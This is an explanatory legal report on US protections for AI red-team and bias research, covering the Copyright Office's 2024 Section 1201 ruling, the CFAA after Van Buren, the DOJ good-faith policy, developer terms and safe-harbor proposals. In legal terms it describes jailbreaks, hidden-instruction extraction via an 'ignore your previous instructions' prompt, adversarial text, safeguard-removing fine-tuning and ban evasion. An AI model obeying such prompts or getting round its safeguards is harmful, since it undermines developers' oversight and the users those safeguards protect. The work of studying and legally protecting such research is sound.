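Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, first narrowed the request to what the evidence supported. She considered only programs in generative AI systems offered as hosted services, and only testing done without the operator's permission. Supporters had given no example of research on a disc player or television, and people who downloaded open models were testing them without trouble. The narrower scope removed most of the disc licensors' worries.

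She did not narrow the purpose, although the disc licensors had called it "effectively without any limit at all". One study in the record had tried jailbreak prompts on 13 kinds of forbidden request, from malware to financial advice, using nearly the same methods for each. She thought this was enough in common to consider trustworthiness research as a single category.

The U.S. Copyright Office also sided with the researchers on fair use. It found that if their work involved any infringement, which was unclear, all four factors that courts weigh would favor them. But the record contained little evidence about what they were gaining access to. Some programs around a model, such as the user interface, are probably under copyright, but nobody had settled whether the model itself is, or whether a customer who types into a chat window ever gains access to it.

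The researchers lost on causation. Even if Section 1201 did not exist, a company that runs a closed service could suspend an account, change the model halfway through a study, refuse to sell more usage or conceal which model is answering. Perlmutter quoted the researchers' own filings. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers", and Longpre and colleagues had said that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

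Perlmutter also looked for projects that Section 1201 had stopped and found none. *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. But nothing suggested that the researchers would have evaded the suspensions if copyright law had been clearer, and they had tested OpenAI, Microsoft and Google chatbots without reported trouble. Perlmutter wrote that researchers did not have to produce a letter threatening a lawsuit, but that the lack of any concrete example mattered because a Section 1201 claim looked so doubtful.

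In the more than a year between the petition and the ruling, the exemption's supporters did not find a single researcher who would describe abandoning a test because of Section 1201. Fear of being identified may partly explain this, but a simpler explanation is that researchers were more worried about their accounts and contracts than about Section 1201.

### Which techniques fall outside the section

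Supporters had described accounts, rate limits and safeguards on a model's output as digital locks. Perlmutter accepted that a login system is a classic access control. But a researcher who opens a new account and enters its password is using the system as designed. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission.

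Rate limits cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. They require the customer to stop sending information for a while, whereas a lock requires information before it grants access. One way around them, called backoff, is to wait longer after each error message, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how.

A safeguard may be a separate program that screens prompts and replies, hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation, or training that makes the model refuse. None of these requires a key. Perlmutter noted that an almost endless variety of prompts gets through and that the line between allowed and forbidden requests is blurred. In one test, a set of filters blocked up to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt.

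| Technique | Register's view, October 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, with valid credentials | Not circumvention | The login system still does its job |
| Waiting longer between requests | Not circumvention | The researcher is trying to stay within the limit |
| Switching internet addresses to avoid a limit | Probably not | One court rejected a similar claim, but the evidence was thin |
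| Jailbreak prompts | Probably not | The system handles them like other prompts |
| Adding seemingly random text that defeats a model's training | Probably not, though closest to traditional circumvention | It may impair the safeguard no more than a clever prompt does |
| Retraining a model on new data (fine-tuning) | Probably not | Harmless retraining can weaken safeguards by accident |
| Breaking into a login system | Could violate the section | Passwords are a classic access control |

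NTIA disagreed about prompts that extract a model's hidden instructions. It reasoned that the company had trained the model not to reveal that text in ordinary use, so a prompt that extracts it circumvents a protective measure. The argument for a violation is stronger here than for most jailbreaks, because the researcher obtains a particular text that somebody wrote and wanted to keep secret. But under the statute, a protective measure gives access when a person supplies the right information with the owner's authority, and here the company gives customers no authorized way to see the text. Perlmutter thought a violation unlikely, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

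On the Register's reading, Section 1201 would not apply to the researcher in the earlier chatbot-leak example. Someone who decrypts an AI model stored on a phone to test it for bias would be in a worse position. Congress named decryption in the definition of circumvention, and the security exemption does not clearly cover bias. The Register did not consider this situation because nobody had given her an example of it.

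### What the ruling is worth in court

Advocates took comfort from this reasoning, and Ilona Cohen of HackerOne called the outcome a partial victory. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, was blunter than Perlmutter, saying the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

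A researcher facing a lawsuit would still be better off with the exemption. An exemption changes the law for three years, and a judge has to apply it to anyone who meets its terms. The Librarian adopted Perlmutter's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), and the resulting rule has no exemption for AI research. Perlmutter's explanation for leaving it out is an official's opinion about what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide such questions for themselves, though they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

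A judge could find much of Perlmutter's reasoning persuasive. She analyzed each technique separately and cited court decisions, and NTIA, which wanted the exemption granted, agreed with her on all but one point. But district court decisions do not bind other courts, and none of those she cited was about an AI model. She also based her findings on a record that she repeatedly called thin. A company with a better-designed safeguard, such as one that requires a secret code for access, could argue that her analysis does not apply.

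Nobody has tested the reasoning on appeal either. Makers of medical devices sued over the exemption for repairing their products, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it as reasonable in September 2026, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026). The opponents of the AI request had won, so they had little reason to bring such a case.

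One phrase in the recommendation could even hurt researchers. When Perlmutter rejected NTIA's version of the text, she described the services as third-party servers that the researchers "have no legal right to access". A company's lawyer could quote her in a dispute over authorization, although she was not interpreting the CFAA.

The statement is probably most useful before anyone sues. A researcher who receives a letter threatening Section 1201 damages can reply with the government's analysis, and a university lawyer deciding whether to approve a project can cite it. That should reduce the fear of Section 1201. The record suggests that more researchers worry mainly about contracts or the CFAA, and the statement does little for them.

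### The 2027 review

Perlmutter invited the researchers to return with better evidence, and the next review is now under way. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office published proposals that would renew the security research exemption with its wording unchanged, so it would still not clearly cover research on bias or harmful output.

AI testing is less certain to be considered again. The Office sorted 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* (Van der Sar) describes requests to make replacement copies of films. None of these concerns AI research, but neither account lists all ten classes. The deadline for petitions passed on August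 24, 2026. If no class covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it will have to wait for the following review or persuade Congress to act.

The Office addressed AI when it renewed the exemption that lets researchers at nonprofit universities bypass locks to analyze large collections of text. In response to publishers' concerns, it said the exemption covers compiling data to train AI models. An academic may therefore break the locks on a collection of e-books to train a model, within the exemption's limits, but has no comparable permission to break the lock on a finished model to check it for bias.

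Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents can respond until February 22, 2027, replies are due on March 22, and hearings will follow in the spring. A stronger case for AI research would probably start with a model stored on a phone or in a car, because the researcher owns the device, no company has to pay for the testing, and encryption clearly blocks access to the model.

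## The US promise not to prosecute good-faith security research

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people who test computers for security flaws in good faith. This promise protects researchers who study bias or dangerous answers less than it protects those who study security. How much less depends on what the CFAA forbids, which courts have not fully settled.

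### What the CFAA forbids

When Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, the internet linked only about 2,000 computers, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) by EFF, a digital rights group that wants to narrow the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* counts seven categories of banned conduct. Two matter most for AI testing: obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access, and damaging a computer, for example by sending it a command that disrupts it. The information offense at first protected only certain financial records. It now protects information on at least every computer that connects to the internet, including those that run online chatbots.

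Most courts take "without authorization" to mean without permission. That is easy to apply to someone who steals a password, but harder for a service that anyone can join with an email address. Congress did define "exceeds authorized access" as using authorized access to get or change information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Before 2021, federal appeals courts split four to four over those words. Under the broad reading, an employee who could open a customer's file at work committed a crime by opening it for a private reason. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that a researcher might violate the CFAA merely by testing a machine-learning service in ways its terms prohibited.

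The Supreme Court ended this split in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had access to a license-plate database for police work. An acquaintance who was cooperating with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate, and he did so using his own password. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three.

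Much of the argument was about the word "so". The government said that a person is not "entitled so to obtain" information if any clearly stated rule forbids getting it in those circumstances. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took "so" to refer to the method the definition had just mentioned, using a computer one has permission to access. If an employee's password opens Folder Y but not Folder X, taking a file from Folder Y for a forbidden purpose does not violate the CFAA, but getting into Folder X does. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". She wrote that under the government's reading, an employee who sent a personal email from a work computer would be a criminal. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, thought property law supported the government's reading, because permission to use someone else's property usually depends on the circumstances.

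Because the rule ignores motive, it protected a corrupt policeman but does not help a well-meaning researcher who bypasses an access restriction.

The Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract alone can close a gate. An analysis in Lawfare points out that the next footnote seems to treat authentication, such as a password check, as decisive. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* is also fairly optimistic that courts will read the gate metaphor narrowly, but acknowledges doubt about terms of service and letters telling someone to stay away.

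### Researchers who break terms of service

The court decision closest to AI trustworthiness research concerned a plan to test hiring websites for bias. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to know whether the sites' algorithms rank candidates differently by race, gender or age. They planned to post fictitious jobs, create profiles for fictitious job seekers and compare the rankings. Each profile would state that the person was not real. The sites they named, including LinkedIn and Monster, prohibited false accounts. In 2016 they joined other researchers in suing the government, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their freedom of speech. Mislove testified that the risk to his students weighed heavily on him.

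In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that the plan was not a crime. He held that a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an authentication gate, and that a website's terms are not such a gate. The terms are long, change often and are read by few people, so they give users poor warning that they are about to commit a crime. Enforcing them through the CFAA would also let every website write its own criminal law. Bates added that courts should resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

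Someone who tests a chatbot from their own paid account could use the same reasoning. But Bates's decision does not bind other courts, and a year later the Supreme Court did not settle the contract question. Bates also noted that breaking a site's terms may still have civil consequences, and he did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter would end a person's permission to visit the site.

The government argued that the researchers had nothing to fear because existing guidance cautioned prosecutors against such cases. John T. Lynch Jr., the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, testified that he did not expect a prosecution but that one was not "impossible". Bates held that the guidance did not make the researchers' fear unreasonable, because it was not binding and the government had not explicitly promised not to prosecute.

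### The charging policy of May 2022

Two years later the Department of Justice published a much more explicit statement in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors. The manual still contained the 2022 text in May 2026, after the 2025 change of administration.

Part of the policy protects everyone who breaks a website's terms, whatever their purpose. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person knowingly entered one that was always off limits to them. Breaking the terms of a service open to the public is not enough, even if a violation automatically ends the user's permission under those terms. The department's examples of conduct it will not charge include lying on a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, which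 is close to what Wilson and Mislove had planned.

The protection has limits that matter for chatbots. The department will still charge a person who gets into someone else's account on a shared service. It also treats any access as unauthorized after a person has received and understood an unambiguous written notice from the company to stop. In the earlier chatbot example, the researcher opened a second account after the company closed the first. A message that only closed the first account might not count as such a notice, but a letter telling the researcher never to use the service again probably would.

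The policy also protects good-faith security research. A prosecutor should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant was doing such research and intended to do it. The policy's definition of this research comes from the Register of Copyrights, who proposed it in 2021 for the Section 1201 exemption. Each condition in the definition raises questions.

The person must access the computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction. The department's example of bad faith is looking for security holes to extort the owner. *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a harder case, in which self-styled ethical hackers prove a flaw in cryptocurrency software by transferring other people's money to themselves, then demand a bounty before returning it. Keeping the money until the owner pays looks much like extortion.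 A researcher who reports a flaw and then asks whether the company offers rewards has a better claim to good faith, though the word "solely" leaves some doubt about anyone who hoped for payment from the start.

The research must target "a security flaw or vulnerability" and be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The word "designed" suggests that careful planning counts even if something goes wrong. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site, that the line around legitimate research is "still murky". According to the site, one common way to cross that line is to download every customer record that a flaw exposes in a database, when a few would have shown that the flaw exists.

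Finally, the researcher must use the findings "primarily" to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer or more secure. "Primarily" is looser than "solely", so the condition seems to allow a researcher to build a reputation on the findings as well.

Prosecutors must also consult the computer crime section before they charge anyone under the CFAA. If the section recommends against a charge of exceeding authorized access, prosecutors need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it. The consultation probably helps researchers, since specialists are more likely to recognize an ordinary test.

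### What the policy cannot do

When the Department of Justice announced the policy, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". If so, the policy changed little in practice. Kerr could not think of a CFAA case where it would have made a substantive difference. But the policy may also reassure people who would otherwise have dropped a test, an effect that past cases would not show.

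By its terms, the policy creates no rights that a defendant can enforce. A defense lawyer can cite it when asking a prosecutor to drop a case, but a prosecutor's failure to follow it is not grounds for a judge to dismiss the case. Federal prosecutors also generally have five years to bring a charge, so a researcher who relies on the policy today could be charged later if the policy changes.

State and foreign prosecutors do not have to follow the federal policy. In 1995 Oregon prosecuted Randal Schwartz for cracking passwords on computers at Intel, where he worked as a system administrator. A Krebs on Security reader, responding to the 2022 policy, described his work as penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Schwartz had a criminal record until 2007.

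The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. Most of the researchers who ask Krebs on Security for advice worry about the company whose flaw they found, not the government. In 2024, OpenAI told a federal court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit, not bringing a CFAA claim, but researchers might reasonably worry about similar accusations.

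The policy may even make a binding answer harder to get. Bates let Wilson and Mislove bring their case because the government had not clearly promised not to prosecute researchers like them. Now that it has, a judge could find that a similar researcher faces no credible threat of prosecution and dismiss the suit without interpreting the CFAA.

### One prompt under the statute

Suppose a customer tells a commercial chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and print them. This is a prompt injection, an input that makes a model act against its designer's intentions. If it works, the customer can read the hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation.

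Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) argue in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that there is a reasonable but uncertain case that such prompts violate the statute. The clearest violator is someone with no right to use the service, such as a person who logs in with a stolen password. Good intentions would not help, because the offense requires only that the person meant to get in.

A customer with a valid account has authorization, but the prompt may exceed it. After *Van Buren*, this depends on whether the hidden instructions are in a different "area" of the computer from the box where the customer types. Albert and colleagues find support for either answer in the opinion. Some passages describe a person entering a forbidden area, whereas the customer stays outside and tricks the system into revealing a secret. Other passages describe obtaining information located in an off-limits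 area, which the customer may have done. A judge would then have to decide whether a filter, or an instruction to keep a secret, is enough to put an area off limits.

The first answer seems stronger, because Barrett treated access as entry and the chatbot sends the text as an ordinary reply. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* likewise calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompts as hacking, since the user doesn't bypass a code restriction or fake a password. It takes the same view of people who retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, because they already have access to the whole model.

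Albert and colleagues also suggest that courts would widen liability if they saw a language model as a powerful database with no separate areas inside it. Under the gates test, the opposite seems more likely, because a customer who is allowed into a system with only one area cannot enter a part that is off limits.

The case for a violation also depends on what the prompt extracts. A model composes a racist joke on request, so the joke was not already stored in a closed part of the computer. The hidden instructions did exist beforehand, as text on the company's machines. Extracting a stranger's phone number from another conversation looks more like getting into someone else's account, which makes the case stronger.

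The damage offense can apply even to a customer with full permission to use the service. It covers anyone who knowingly sends a command and thereby intentionally impairs a system or its data. Courts generally do not count a leak of information as damage, so extracting the hidden instructions would probably not qualify. A prompt might qualify if it shuts down the service or corrupts the answers other customers receive. A federal appeals court found that a union could have damaged an employer's systems by flooding them with calls and emails. A researcher who sends thousands of automated prompts therefore has a legal reason to limit the load, though accidentally slowing a service should not count as intentional damage.

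An attacker can also hide the prompt on a web page and wait for someone else's AI assistant to read it, which makes it less clear who accessed the computer. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that a person, not the AI agent, does the accessing, but Masnick (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit* that it can be hard to tell which person.

A defendant might also argue that the First Amendment protects a prompt in plain English. Albert and colleagues doubt that a damage claim over a sentence like "Ignore your instructions" would survive that argument, although a court could decide that the sentence works like computer code and deserves less protection. The closest precedent they found was a 2008 dispute over a planned conference talk by MIT students on how to ride Boston's subway for free. The transit authority claimed that giving the talk would violate the damage provision. At a hearing the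 judge said this reading was probably wrong, but the parties settled before he issued an opinion.

### The gap for AI testing

The good-faith provision does not clearly cover testing whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men. The definition mentions "safety" only in the condition on how researchers use their findings.

Many tests for bias or toxic output violate only a company's terms, and the department does not charge anyone for that alone, which narrows the gap. The gap still matters when a researcher does something that prosecutors could otherwise charge, such as continuing after a written order to stop.

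| Test, from the researcher's own account | Does it violate the CFAA? | Treatment under the 2022 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for biased or toxic answers, against the terms | Probably not | No charge for breaking the terms alone |
| Extracting the hidden instructions | Disputed | Chargeable only if code puts the text in a closed area; prosecutors should decline if this is good-faith security research |
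| Extracting another customer's data | Stronger case that it does | Possibly chargeable; prosecutors should decline if this is good-faith security research |
| Looking for a security flaw after a clear written order to stop | Disputed | Access is unauthorized, but prosecutors should decline if the research is in good faith |
| Testing for bias after the same order | Disputed | Access is unauthorized, and the good-faith provision does not clearly apply |

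On April 16, 2024, a day after Lynch wrote to the Copyright Office, HackerOne asked the department to close this gap in the charging policy. It also asked the government to work with companies and researchers on common expectations for such tests, and to adapt the legal frameworks for sharing cyber threat information to cover AI faults as well.

The Department of Justice responded that October through Nicole Argentieri, then head of its Criminal Division. It said it would consult outsiders on updating its Vulnerability Disclosure Framework to account for good-faith research into AI systems. The framework advises organizations on how to invite outside testing, so updating it would not change whom prosecutors may charge. According to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*, Argentieri said that good-faith research "can coexist with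 the statutes that we enforce", but that much about AI was "still unsettled". HackerOne applauded the department's support for AI research.

A year later, HackerOne was still asking the government to protect broader AI research. In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sent to the White House science office on October 27, it wrote that "no action has yet been taken" to extend protection to that research, and it asked the office to lead an effort across agencies. The charging policy had not changed by May 2026. By then HackerOne had also turned to industry. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that HackerOne was building a voluntary safe harbor for companies to offer AI researchers.

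The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on December 3, 2026, but it was about how corporations should manage their own use of the technology. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department promised in the nine-page memo to prosecute AI misconduct under existing law and not to create a new legal regime.

### The case for leaving the policy alone

Prosecutors have good reason to be wary of wider wording. Kerr observed that a lot of hacking could already fall under good-faith security research. If the policy covered every kind of AI trustworthiness research, someone who broke into a hospital's computers and copied patient files could claim to be checking a diagnostic model for racial bias. That claim would be hard to disprove, because measuring bias often requires many people's records. HackerOne's proposal would not treat copying large volumes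 of data as good-faith research. This would rule out the hospital intruder's excuse, but it might also exclude some of the research the proposal is meant to protect.

There is also little evidence that prosecutors are causing the problem. Neither of HackerOne's letters named an AI researcher whom federal prosecutors had charged or threatened. Under a wider policy, companies could still sue researchers and close their accounts, which seems to worry researchers more than prosecution does. Albert and colleagues favor voluntary promises from companies and an amended statute, which would give researchers protection that prosecutors could not simply withdraw.

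Widening the policy would not give intruders automatic immunity. Prosecutors would still look for evidence of good faith and of efforts to avoid harm, and specialists would review the case. Under the present policy, prosecutors should also consider whether a case has more deterrent value because it involves a new area of crime or a "novel or sophisticated technique". This could count against AI researchers, since an unfamiliar attack on a chatbot could fit that description.

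An amendment covering only people who use their own accounts and avoid other people's data would carry little risk, but it would also add little because most of them already have protection. It would help most when a researcher keeps testing for bias after a company has told them in writing to stop. Companies can object most strongly then, because the researcher can no longer claim to have misunderstood the terms. But the department already tells prosecutors to decline such a case if the researcher is looking for a security flaw in good faith, so a company's refusal alone does not justify giving bias research less protection.

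## Developers' terms of service and their promises not to sue

The Register of Copyrights concluded in 2024 that AI researchers' difficulties came more from companies' terms of service and account closures than from Section 1201. A company can waive its own terms, so researchers have asked AI developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), still in force in August 2026, bans circumventing safety filters, for example by "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking and prompt injection only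 when done "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Researchers can ask for authorization, but Feffer and colleagues got no reply when they asked several companies for permission to attack closed models.

Anthropic also forbids banned users from returning through another account. If the chatbot in the earlier example were Anthropic's, the researcher who opened a second account would break this rule even if every later prompt were harmless.

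Large tests depend on automation, which the consumer terms restrict as well. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar automated access, "whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless Anthropic has explicitly allowed it or the customer uses an API key, which lets a program send requests straight to the model. OpenAI tells consumers not to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" and has separate terms for its API. A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers repeats the ban on bypassing safety mitigations, so researchers who move to the API can automate their tests but still may not bypass those mitigations.

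The API may also lack features of the consumer product, such as saved conversations. To test those features without breaking the terms, a researcher has to type every prompt by hand. At one prompt a minute, the 22,500 attacks in Feffer and colleagues' main experiment would take 375 hours.

Other rules concern what the model produces. Google bans generating content that facilitates hate speech, harassment or self-harm. Under a literal reading, a researcher testing for hate speech breaks this rule only if the model complies, so the more serious the fault the researcher finds, the clearer the violation. But Google treats even attempts to generate some kinds of banned content as violations, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

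Google may make exceptions to its generative AI use policy for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The company announced these exceptions in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* and added that the update did not change how it enforces its rules. A researcher cannot know before a test whether Google will grant an exception, and a clearer statute would not remove this uncertainty because it comes from the company's discretion.

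Anthropic's consumer terms contain an even broader clause, which bars customers from using the service for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A sound study showing that a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than it gives men would harm its developer's reputation. Anthropic probably had fraud and abuse in mind, but the wording does not exempt research.

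These contracts can also shift costs to the researcher. Anthropic's consumer terms require customers to cover the company's losses, including reasonable attorneys' fees, from any breach or alleged breach. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organizations, which could include universities, and only for claims by third parties.

US customers can appeal a suspension to OpenAI's support team. They must take most legal disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* commit the company to acting "reasonably and objectively" when it decides whether to suspend someone, and allow customers to go to their local courts.

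### Researchers who lost their accounts

A company that objects to a test can easily close the tester's account, so it rarely needs to go to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or what the researchers had done.

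They do describe the case of Reid Southen, the Midjourney user mentioned earlier. Southen, an artist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published their findings about the model's "visual plagiarism problem" in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without giving a warning or a reason. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company banned credit cards and email addresses, which made each new account harder to open. Southen later co-wrote the 2024 safe harbor paper with 22 others, so this account comes partly from the person who lost the money. The paper also reports that he had no chance to appeal, although its comparison of developers lists Midjourney as one of three with an appeals process.

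Longpre and colleagues write that many researchers are nervous about testing OpenAI's models, even though the company often enforces its usage policy loosely. Many wait until someone else has tried a kind of test and then copy the method. Some choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or share sensitive findings only with friends. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

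These observations come from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who were too worried to do the research. It also leaves out people who tested without trouble and never thought to mention it.

### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues published a comparison of seven AI developers' policies.

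| Developer, early 2024 | Legal protection for outside testers | Explains enforcement to the user | Appeal against a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus some research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's sole discretion | No | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, at the company's sole discretion | No | None found |
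| Cohere | Allowed attacks on its API if testers reported harmful output, but made no promise not to sue | No | None found |
| Google | None found | To some extent | None found |
| Inflection | None found | To some extent | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | No | Yes |

No company in the comparison fully protected research on faults other than security holes. Companies' statements about outside research also did not match what their terms allowed. OpenAI wrote in its publication policy that it was important for "the broader world" to be able to evaluate its products, but when Longpre and colleagues emailed the company to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy, they got no answer.

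Eight of the paper's authors announced an open letter in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The letter, which more than 350 people went on to sign, asked companies for legal and technical protections. The post argued that companies had authorized only a small group of researchers of their own choosing to test models that millions of people were already using.

The first protection, a legal safe harbor, has four parts. The company promises not to bring a Section 1201 claim over the research, and it treats the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws. It waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues, it takes steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company is not the sole judge of good faith.

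The second protection, a technical safe harbor, protects the researcher's account. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and it does not restrict a study because the results might hurt its interests. It offers an access program with independent review of proposals, hears appeals, and reinstates researchers it suspended by mistake.

Researchers would accept rules in return, most of which security testers already follow. They would test only the systems the company's policy covers and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. They would report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not deliberately look at other people's data, and if a fault exposed some, they would stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

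In the chatbot example, the researcher would have to stop as soon as the chatbot revealed a stranger's phone number. This settles how much data a researcher may collect, which the Justice Department's definition leaves open. But nobody outside the company could then measure the leak, and a researcher who had deleted every copy would have little evidence if the company denied it.

### Why developers hesitate

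Stanford HAI attributes companies' reluctance to a fear of exposing flaws in their products. Another, more legitimate reason is that researchers can be hard to distinguish from criminals. A researcher testing whether a chatbot refuses to write working malware may type the same words as a criminal who wants the malware. The company sees the prompts and some account details, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues say the challenge in protecting accounts is to tell the two apart without notable costs to developers.

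Anthropic bans so many accounts that judging each one individually would take a lot of staff time. It banned 1.45 million between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If an employee spent ten minutes reviewing each ban, the work would take about 240,000 hours, or roughly 240 people working full time for those six months. Presumably few of the accounts belonged to researchers, but the company would have to find those few among the rest.

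People with aims other than research could also try to exploit a promise not to sue. A rival could collect millions of a model's answers to train its own system and call the project an evaluation. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person actually did, which a court can examine afterward. Someone who broke the rules would never have been protected, so the threat of a lawsuit would still deter misuse.

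This reply is persuasive about lawsuits, because a company that suspects theft could still sue, and the defendant would have to justify the work in court. It is less persuasive about account bans, because a company that leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates may be letting an attack continue. A developer therefore gives up much less by making the legal promise than the technical one, which may explain why companies have been more willing to offer it.

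### Telling researchers from attackers

Longpre and colleagues suggest several ways to protect researchers' accounts, all of which use information beyond the prompts. In one, researchers would register before they begin by filing a form with their names, institution, API key, timeline and the banned topics they mean to test. If the company's filters later flagged the account, an employee could look at the form. The company would then check whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the prompts match the registered plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. It could suspend unregistered accounts as before.

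This would greatly reduce the number of bans that need careful review. But Southen, an independent artist, might have failed the first test, and so might many of the independent researchers who had the most trouble getting permission in Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' 2017 study. The company would also learn from the registration what a researcher is about to look for. It could quietly fix those faults before the researcher looked, which would help its users but make the product look safer than it had been. Even registered researchers could lose access, because the plan lets a company that still has concerns suspend the account before contacting the institution.

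Anthropic already offers something similar to people whose legitimate work runs into its safeguards on hacking or biology. They can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. These programs are meant for people who want to use the model, whereas a red team wants to test whether the ordinary safeguards hold. Still, they show that a developer can identify some trusted customers by asking who they are.

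A trusted intermediary, such as a university or nonprofit, could instead approve researchers, give them access through its own API keys, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues suggested a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers.

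An intermediary would spare the company much of the work and make it harder for the company to favor friendly researchers. But a university that is accountable for misuse has a reason to turn down the riskiest projects, which may include the most useful ones. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might choose only a few partners, or leave out those critical of them.

An appeals process would help researchers whom the company suspends anyway. Ideally, an independent reviewer would apply published criteria and decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days. Handling appeals takes less work than reviewing every project in advance, because most researchers will never need to appeal. Waiting for a decision can still ruin a study if the company changes the model in the meantime, because results from before and after the suspension would not be comparable.

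### Security flaws and model behavior since 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In its July 2024 bug bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed its policy. It generally did not pay for such research, on the grounds that a model's bad behavior is not a discrete bug that engineers can fix directly.

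OpenAI's rules still left it unclear whether jailbreak research was legally protected. The rules required researchers to test only systems that were in scope, but put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope". The most likely reading is that jailbreaks earned no reward but still had legal protection, because otherwise the promise about model research would have meant nothing. A cautious researcher could reasonably have wanted OpenAI to confirm that in writing.

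OpenAI also kept more control over publication than the proposal would have given it. Researchers had to keep a flaw secret until the company's security team authorized them to disclose it. The team aimed to do so within 90 days but did not guarantee it, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted a period agreed in advance.

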